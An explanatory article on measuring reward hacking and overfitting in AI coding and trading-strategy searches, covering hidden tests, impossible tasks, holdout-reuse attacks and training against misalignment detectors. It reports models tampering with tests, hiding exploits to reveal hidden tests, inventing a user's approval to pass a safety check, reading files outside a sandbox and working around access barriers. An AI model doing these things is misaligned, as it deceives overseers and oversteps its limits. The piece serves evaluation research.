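Hidden tests are the closest equivalent of a holdout for a finished coding model. In *FrogNano* (2026), the model gets a description of a bug and can edit anything in the project. The grading program then discards the model's changes to the graded test files and runs tests the model has not seen. The model therefore gains nothing by weakening the visible tests, and *FrogNano* records such an attempt as present but not effective.

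*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a way to measure reward hacking with hidden tests. On 30 systems programming tasks, the visible tests check features separately and the hidden tests check how the features work together. The difference between the two pass rates is used to measure reward hacking. A program with a special case for each visible test would fail the hidden tests, but so would a program written in good faith whose features work only separately, so the difference probably overstates hacking.

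Hidden tests can also miss cheating when the final answer is right. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts prohibited changes to the tests as hacking even when the model also solves the problem. In a second method from the same study, a language model judges the final code without seeing the earlier steps, so the two methods can disagree about the same run.

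Impossible tasks avoid much of this ambiguity. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters ordinary programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test expects 2 + 3 to equal 6. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate shows how often it cheats. This resembles running a strategy search on artificial markets with no predictable returns, except that a trading strategy can still profit there by luck, while no honest solution can pass an impossible task.

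### How often models cheat in these tests

Published rates vary widely, as the table shows for several models from 2026. The MirrorCode figure comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, as reported in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). The rates on impossible problems come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, and those for the planted shortcut come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

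| What the researchers measured | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted hacks on an early version of MirrorCode | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 80% |
| Hacks on impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% |
| Hacks on impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% |
| Attacks on a planted shortcut in very hard security problems | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% |
| Attacks on a planted shortcut in very hard security problems | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |
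| Hacks on new kinds of computer-use task | Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 15% |
| Cheating that earned a reward in coding environments during training | Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 0.06% |

Much of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted. In training environments shared by several Claude models, Anthropic flagged attempts to obtain answers or hidden tests in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, depending on the model. Successful attempts were much rarer. In coding environments, cheating was rewarded in 0.12% to 0.44% of episodes for earlier models and 0.06% for Mythos 5.1.

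Researchers choose impossible problems because they create a strong incentive to cheat, so the results are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often they cheat in ordinary work. Rogero cites a review of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which found severe cases of models overstating their success or evading oversight in nearly 2% of transcripts.

Telling models not to cheat has had mixed results. In METR's 2025 experiment, the reward hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, 70% when it asked the model not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked the model to use only methods the task's designer intended. Rogero gives no sample sizes, but with 20 runs per prompt, a rate of 80% would have a standard error of nine percentage points, so most of these differences could be chance. In the later tests on impossible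 coding problems, an instruction against hacking lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 37.5% to 20.0% and Opus 4.6's from 45.0% to 37.5%. On impossible computer-use tasks, the same kind of instruction raised Opus 4.6's rate from 24.0% to 31.6%.

Studies also disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* found that they generally do, except for Claude models, while SpecBench, a benchmark of long programming tasks, found that they cheat less. A developer therefore cannot assume that the next model will cheat less just because it has less need to.

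GPT-6 Astra's rate of zero is encouraging, but it comes from a narrow test. OpenAI placed a second target in the software surrounding some of its hardest security problems, where it was easier to reach than the real one. Training had penalized Astra for cheating on other tasks, and the test measured whether it would also avoid cheating here. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly 1.3% of the time. OpenAI cautions that results from two planted targets are weak evidence about other situations, and that models sometimes recognize a test.

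### Tasks newer than the training data

A coding model may pass a test because it saw the answer in training. Developers try to prevent this by removing test problems from the training data, a process called decontamination. Lyu and colleagues, for example, excluded any training problem that overlapped with two standard mathematics tests. But a text-matching filter can miss a reworded problem or a discussion of its solution.

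Testing a model on tasks written after its training data ends is safer, for the same reason that walk-forward validation tests a trading strategy on a later period. The training data for Mythos 5.1 ends in June 2026, so the model cannot have memorized the fix for a bug first reported that August. If a model does much worse on the newer tasks, it may have memorized the older ones, though the newer tasks may also be harder.

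A task's date offers no protection if the model can look up the answer. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects. According to Rogero, the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. If Opus had solved 80% of the tasks, it would have worked out the answer itself on only about 30% of them. It might have solved some of the others without the solution, so 30% would be a lower limit on its ability. To measure that ability directly, the tester has to remove the solution from the project's history and restrict access to the internet.

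A model can also be tested on tasks written after it was trained. After Astra finished training, OpenAI wrote an evaluation in which the model encounters a barrier, such as an access-denied message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra's training could not have included these tests, so its lower rate is better evidence of improvement than a score on an old benchmark would be.

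### Staged release and paper trading

OpenAI simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, much like paper trading. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol on matched tasks. A simulation like this omits how employees would have responded to the new model's work, just as paper trading omits how the market would have responded to an order.

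A staged release is closer to trading with a small amount of real money. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's use within the company, then allowed wider use before releasing it to the public. The early stages limit the damage from a mistake, and each stage provides a larger sample. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model satisfied a check by inventing a quotation in which the user approved a deletion. At a rate of 0.01%, finding one such case would probably take about 30,000 completions, far more than people could read.

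Adding testers can help, and so can adding data. An outside partner found that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. The partner then searched its earlier records and found that the previous model had done the same.

The comparison with trading is weaker here because live trading eventually shows a firm its actual profit, whereas user complaints and automated monitors are only further proxies. A user may never notice that a program is wrong. Testing an AI agent can also do real damage, while paper trading can't lose money. Rogero describes how OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks, in July 2026, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

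### What independent checks cost and miss

Better checks usually take more resources. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 methods of judging robots. It found that the fewer resources a method needed, and the earlier and more often it gave a verdict, the less a high score indicated about whether the robot had done the task. A person watching the robot can judge almost any task, but slowly. The robot's own confidence is available at every moment with almost no extra work, but it describes the model rather than the result. A developer with limited resources can run a light check on every output and use a more demanding one on a random sample.

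A second check is also less useful if it shares the first one's flaws. If the engineers who wrote the visible tests also write the hidden ones, they may omit the same kinds of input, and the two pass rates can agree even though many programs don't work. Beigi and colleagues found a similar weakness in a method that looks for exploits by comparing two reward models. That method did much worse than their own against flattery and gaming of tests, which they attribute to biases that both reward models had learned from the same data. Anthropic used one Claude model to detect cheating by another, so a hack that neither model recognizes would not appear in Anthropic's figures.

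A model may also gain access to the tests meant to check it. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions on one task to reveal the hidden tests. Any score it earned after seeing those tests would not have been an independent check.

For some work there may be no independent check. A computer can verify a formal proof, and experts can usually tell whether a program works. But nobody can yet score a forecast for 2040, and reviewers may be unable to tell whether a plan for a long research project is good or only persuasive. If they can't, auditing 300 plans would give a precise estimate of how often the plans persuade reviewers, but not of how often they are good. The developer can test the model on similar questions with known answers, but then has to assume that it behaves the same way on questions nobody can check.

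## Keeping the check from becoming a target

A check is independent only until someone uses its results to decide what to try next. After that, the search is partly optimizing for the check, so a good result is weaker evidence. How much weaker depends mostly on how much information the search gets from the check. A trader who uses holdout data once and then stops can't exploit it, but a training algorithm that adjusts a model after every score can fit the check as closely as any other reward.

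### Why a holdout wears out

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how much reusing a holdout can inflate a classifier's score. The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 variables and a label of +1 or −1. All the data were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in both. The analyst then combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the same holdout.

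About 5% of the variables, or 500 of the 10,000, pass such a check by chance. Those that pass have an average correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels, so each one alone would predict the labels correctly about 50.6% of the time. Combining all 500 multiplies that advantage over guessing by roughly the square root of 500, or 22, which raises the accuracy to 63%.

The luck threshold used for backtests would not have detected this. The best of 10,000 worthless classifiers should score about 51.9% on 10,000 examples, because K(10,000) is 3.86 and the standard error is half a percentage point. That formula applies when a search picks one trial, but this analyst combined small hints from 500. A fund makes the same mistake if it tests hundreds of trading signals on one holdout, combines the survivors, and reports the portfolio's result on that holdout.

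In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a similar attack on machine-learning competitions. Kaggle, a website that hosts them, scores each entry on a public part of the test set during the competition and ranks the final entries on a private part. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored at least 50%, and takes the majority answer to each question. With 4,000 public questions and 1,000 submissions, the combined entry should score about 61% on the public leaderboard and 50% on the private one.

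### Revealing less at each use

Dwork and colleagues proposed a program called Thresholdout, which controls access to the holdout:

1. The analyst asks a question, such as how accurate a classifier is, and the program computes the answer on both the training data and the holdout.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
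3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout answer with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so no single holdout example has much influence on what the analyst sees. In the experiment with random labels, a threshold of four percentage points prevented the overfitting. When 20 of the variables had a weak but real relationship to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

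The formal guarantee is much less practical. It allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. But by the paper's formula, answering 1,000 questions to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, when up to ten of them may reveal overfitting, takes about 17 million holdout examples. Five years of daily returns provide 1,260 examples, and the proof also assumes that examples are independent. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment than the proof requires.

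Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It publishes a new score only if an entry beats the participant's previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the margin is one point and a participant's entries score 70.0, 70.6, 71.4, 70.9 and 72.1, the Ladder rounds to the nearest point and shows 70, 70, 71, 71 and 72. This hides small differences, such as the second entry's gain over the first, that the majority-vote attack exploits.

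For *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the attack can push the error of an ordinary leaderboard up in proportion to the first expression below, while the second limits the Ladder's error, ignoring constants:

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left(\frac{\ln k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Going from 1,000 submissions to 10,000 therefore roughly triples the first error but raises the second limit by only about 10%. In simulated attacks on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce among *k* random entries. It also did little harm in normal use. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rerun a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, the top ten barely changed.

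But the Ladder has weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small.

Limiting feedback works because it limits how many final models a search could produce. If a search receives only ten yes-or-no answers from the holdout, it can see 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of answers, so it can produce at most that many final models if everything else is fixed. However the search uses the answers, luck can inflate the final score by no more than if it had picked the best of 1,024 fixed models, which is about 2.3 percentage points on 5,000 examples. An exact score on 4,000 labels has 4,001 possible values, so it can carry as much information as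 about 12 yes-or-no answers.

This protection works only against lucky results. If the check itself has a flaw, such as a test file that an agent can overwrite, a single result of "improved" is enough to reward the agent for exploiting it.

### Opening the holdout once

The strictest limit is to use the holdout data only once. In Zhang's system for researching trading strategies, the search program has no access to the holdout. The system writes a permanent receipt before opening it, and the holdout counts as used even if the test then crashes. The rules, costs and pass marks are fixed before the first result, and changing any of them starts a new campaign.

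When Zhang asked for the holdout test of the options rule whose Sharpe ratio later fell to 0.26, the file with the rule's exact specification was missing. Before opening the holdout, Zhang rebuilt the specification and confirmed that it reproduced the recorded discovery result to six decimal places. Guessing at the specification and correcting it after the test would have meant using the holdout twice.

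Because the holdout can be used only once, it is also important not to waste it. In one campaign, Zhang left the holdout unopened because every rule had already failed validation, so no result could have changed the decision. In another, Zhang used the holdout before measuring the real trading costs, and now requires that measurement first.

The system marks a holdout period as used only for the candidate tested on it. But a researcher who tests ten candidates on the same six months is still choosing among ten results, and if they design an eleventh after seeing those results, they already know something about the period. They then have to wait for new data to run a truly fresh test.

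Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *EVOQUANTLAB*, instead let an AI system revise its own research rules after each round of searching, but only on the basis of development data. They also run searches with the same number of trials on shuffled data. If *B* such searches produce *b* winners at least as good as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

With 19 shuffled searches, the real winner must beat all of them to be significant at the 5% level. Unlike the K(N) formula, this comparison can account for a search that learns from its results, if the shuffled searches learn in the same way. The system's final test is less informative. The system beat four other AI systems on Chinese shares, with a Sharpe-like ratio of 1.6, but the test lasted less than four months, and a ratio like this has a standard error of about 1.9 over that period.

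### How quickly large test sets wear out

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, often seeing their full scores, and the damage has been smaller than these attacks suggest. The best-known evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

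Newer models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than older ones did. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older type of model fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If overfitting to the old test sets had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because researchers developed them after those sets had been reused the most. The ranking of models also hardly changed on either benchmark. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original ImageNet scores by choosing the easiest new images.

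The same year, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. Where overfitting may have occurred, it usually changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. One exception had only 90 public test examples, and another had about 4,000 recordings from just seven people. The second case is closer to finance, where thousands of daily returns may include only one or two market crashes. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also shows competitions where public and private scores differed widely, and treats the private scores as the better guide.

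Sample size explains much of the difference between these benchmarks and backtests. On 10,000 images, an improvement of five percentage points is at least seven times the standard error of the difference between two independent models. A Sharpe ratio of 0.5 over five years is only about one standard error above zero. Researchers who follow scores on a large test set are therefore mostly following real improvements rather than the noise that dominates backtests.

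Small AI benchmarks are more exposed to overfitting. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, an abstract puzzle competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If 10,000 independent systems each had a 50% chance of solving any given task, the luckiest would be expected to score about 69%.

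*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested whether AI agents that do machine-learning research overfit their test data faster than people do. Claude agents worked on eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. Agents told only whether each model beat the previous best did at least as well as those that saw full scores. With 50 submissions and 5,000 validation examples, this restriction guarantees that the measured accuracy of the seventh model to beat the previous best is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy.

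The researchers also had another agent summarize a successful method in 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words. A fresh agent given only that summary and the training data could largely match the original result. A summary that short cannot carry many quirks of the validation data, which suggests the improvements were real.

The result changed when the agents could read the validation data and had instructions to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never used. Those gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from a short summary. Using that failure as a test for overfitting caught all the overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9% of those that were not overfitted. Validation data becomes less reliable only slowly in ordinary research, but this depends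 on how people set up the search. An agent with access to the data and a strong incentive can overfit quickly.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, reached a similar conclusion about agents that enter Kaggle competitions. Choosing earlier agents' final entries by test score instead of validation score would have raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gap is luck, because choosing by test score favours entries that were lucky on the test. The Meta team hid the validation answers, scored every entry on the same data, and kept separate data for the final choice. Their agents then kept improving slightly between 24 and 72 hours of work, whereas overfitting would have made them worse. They attribute most of the earlier problem to noisy evaluation, such as bugs and lucky data splits.

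### A luck threshold inside the search

Gençay recalculated the luck threshold after every trial, which let the search influence this check directly. The search accepted a strategy only if it beat both the previous best and the current threshold, and the accepted strategy then had to beat the final threshold too.

The threshold B is √V × K(N), where V is the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios and N is their number. An extra trial always raises K(N), but it can lower V. Suppose the new trial's ratio exactly equals the average of the earlier ones:

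1. The variance is the sum of squared distances from the average, divided by N − 1. The new trial adds nothing to the sum, but the divisor becomes N.
2. The standard deviation √V therefore falls by a fraction of about 1/(2N).
3. For large N, K(N) is roughly √(2 ln N), which rises by a fraction of about 1/(2N ln N).
4. Adding the two changes gives

$$\frac{\Delta B}{B} \approx -\frac{1}{2N}\left(1-\frac{1}{\ln N}\right)$$

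This is negative for any N above 2.7, so an average trial lowers the threshold. After 100 trials, each additional one lowers it by about 0.4%.

In the worked case of 100 trials with a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold was 1.27, and a strategy with a ratio of 1.2 would fail. Thirty more trials with exactly average results would cut the standard deviation to 0.44 and the threshold to 1.15, and the same strategy would pass. An agent could lower the threshold this way by submitting mediocre near-copies of earlier strategies.

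At 100 trials, adding a result within about 0.85 standard deviations of the average lowers the threshold. About 60% of results in a normal distribution are that close. The other 40% raise it enough that an honest search still raises its threshold on average. Exploiting the formula requires unusually many trials with near-average results.

Gençay tested two defences. The first sets a minimum variance of 0.12, taken from earlier searches, which limits how far the threshold can fall. The second never lets the threshold fall. When Gençay inserted thirty mediocre near-copies into twelve recorded searches, the threshold fell by a median of 0.18 with no defence and by 0.05 with the first defence. After the insertion, four of the twelve searches accepted a strategy with no defence, compared with one under each defence.

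A milder problem remains if the threshold is never lowered. Once a search has accepted a strategy, testing a bold new one could raise the threshold permanently, so filling the remaining trials with harmless variations may produce a better result.

Gençay also tested whether a language model would exploit the formula without being told to. When GPT-4.1 was shown a threshold that could fall, a median of 69% of its strategies were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it was shown only raw scores and 64% when the threshold could not fall. The differences are in the expected direction, but they may be due to chance because there were only three searches per setting.

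All 16 searches without the threshold reported a strategy, whereas 36 of the 37 searches with it certified none. Beating the luck threshold corresponds to a deflated Sharpe ratio of only 0.5, which is more lenient than the usual pass mark of 0.95. One version also used the threshold as a stopping rule, ending the search once the threshold had matched or exceeded the best score for three trials in a row. This version stopped after eight or nine trials and cost about $0.10, compared with $1.80 for a full search.

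These results don't show how many good strategies the threshold rejects, because Gençay did not plant a strategy with a real edge in any of the searches. A rough calculation suggests that it could reject many. With the variance floor, the final threshold after about 103 trials is a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.88. Over five years, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 has about a 40% chance of scoring below 0.88, and one with a true ratio of 0.5 has about an 80% chance. So even if no strategy passes, the search may have included one worth trading.

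### Selecting with a detector or training against it

Training on a check gives a search far more feedback than any of the cases above. Suppose an AI developer has a detector for misaligned models, whose goals differ from the ones the developer intended. The developer could use it to test finished models and discard those that fail, or could include its result in the training reward.

Suppose that 10% of the developer's training methods produce an aligned model, and that the detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 models trained with randomly chosen methods, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. Half of the passing models are therefore aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

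$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})} = \frac{1}{9}\times 9 = 1$$

Discarding models that fail the check has raised the chance that a model we keep is aligned from 10% to 50%, but it takes an average of 5.6 training runs to get one that passes.

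Now suppose the developer rewards models for passing, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. Training will probably make that small change instead of the much larger one needed to align the model. Nearly all models then pass, so passing is almost no evidence of alignment, and the chance that a passing model is aligned is still about 10%. More generally, training against a monitor can teach a model to hide the behavior the monitor is meant to detect.

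The 50% is calculated from the assumptions, while the 10% is a prediction about what training will change. Selection also depends on the developer accepting the first model that passes. Choosing the highest-scoring of many models would favour those the detector overrates, just as using a reward model to choose the best of many answers favours those the reward model overrates. A developer who redesigns the training method after each failure also learns from the detector, but only from one pass-or-fail result per run.

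The example assumes that each new run has an independent 10% chance of success, which is optimistic. Suppose instead that alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, so that 20% of methods work, or so hard that none do. The average success rate is still 10%. But if the developer keeps trying until a model passes, that model has a 69% chance of being aligned in the easy case and no chance in the hard one, or about 35% overall. A long run of failures is a sign that alignment is hard. Selection also helps much less when the methods are poor and the detector is weak. If 1% of methods work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

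Some researchers reply that training on a check can still be the better choice, because it may produce more aligned models as well as more models that pass. The table compares several possibilities.

| Use of the detector | Models that are aligned | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
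| Training, no effect on alignment | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Training, some effect on alignment | 30% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Training, large effect on alignment | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Training, detector still partly works | 30% | 100% | 30% | 59% |

Training on the detector beats selection in the last two rows, and it also takes fewer runs to produce a model that passes. It could also be better in the third row if the developer can do only one run and will use the model whether or not it passes, because the model then has a 30% chance of being aligned instead of 10%.

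The row that applies depends on the check. A check that a weak model cannot yet fool may do more good early in training, if the values it encourages persist as the model becomes more capable. A score for admitting few mistakes would be bad to train on at any stage, because a dishonest model can raise it by not admitting its mistakes.

A developer with two detectors can train on one and save the other for selecting models. If training on the first raises the share of aligned models to 30%, and the second still passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, then 79% of the models that pass the second are aligned. This works only if training on the first detector does not also teach misaligned models to pass the second, and the more the two detectors have in common, the more likely it is to do so.
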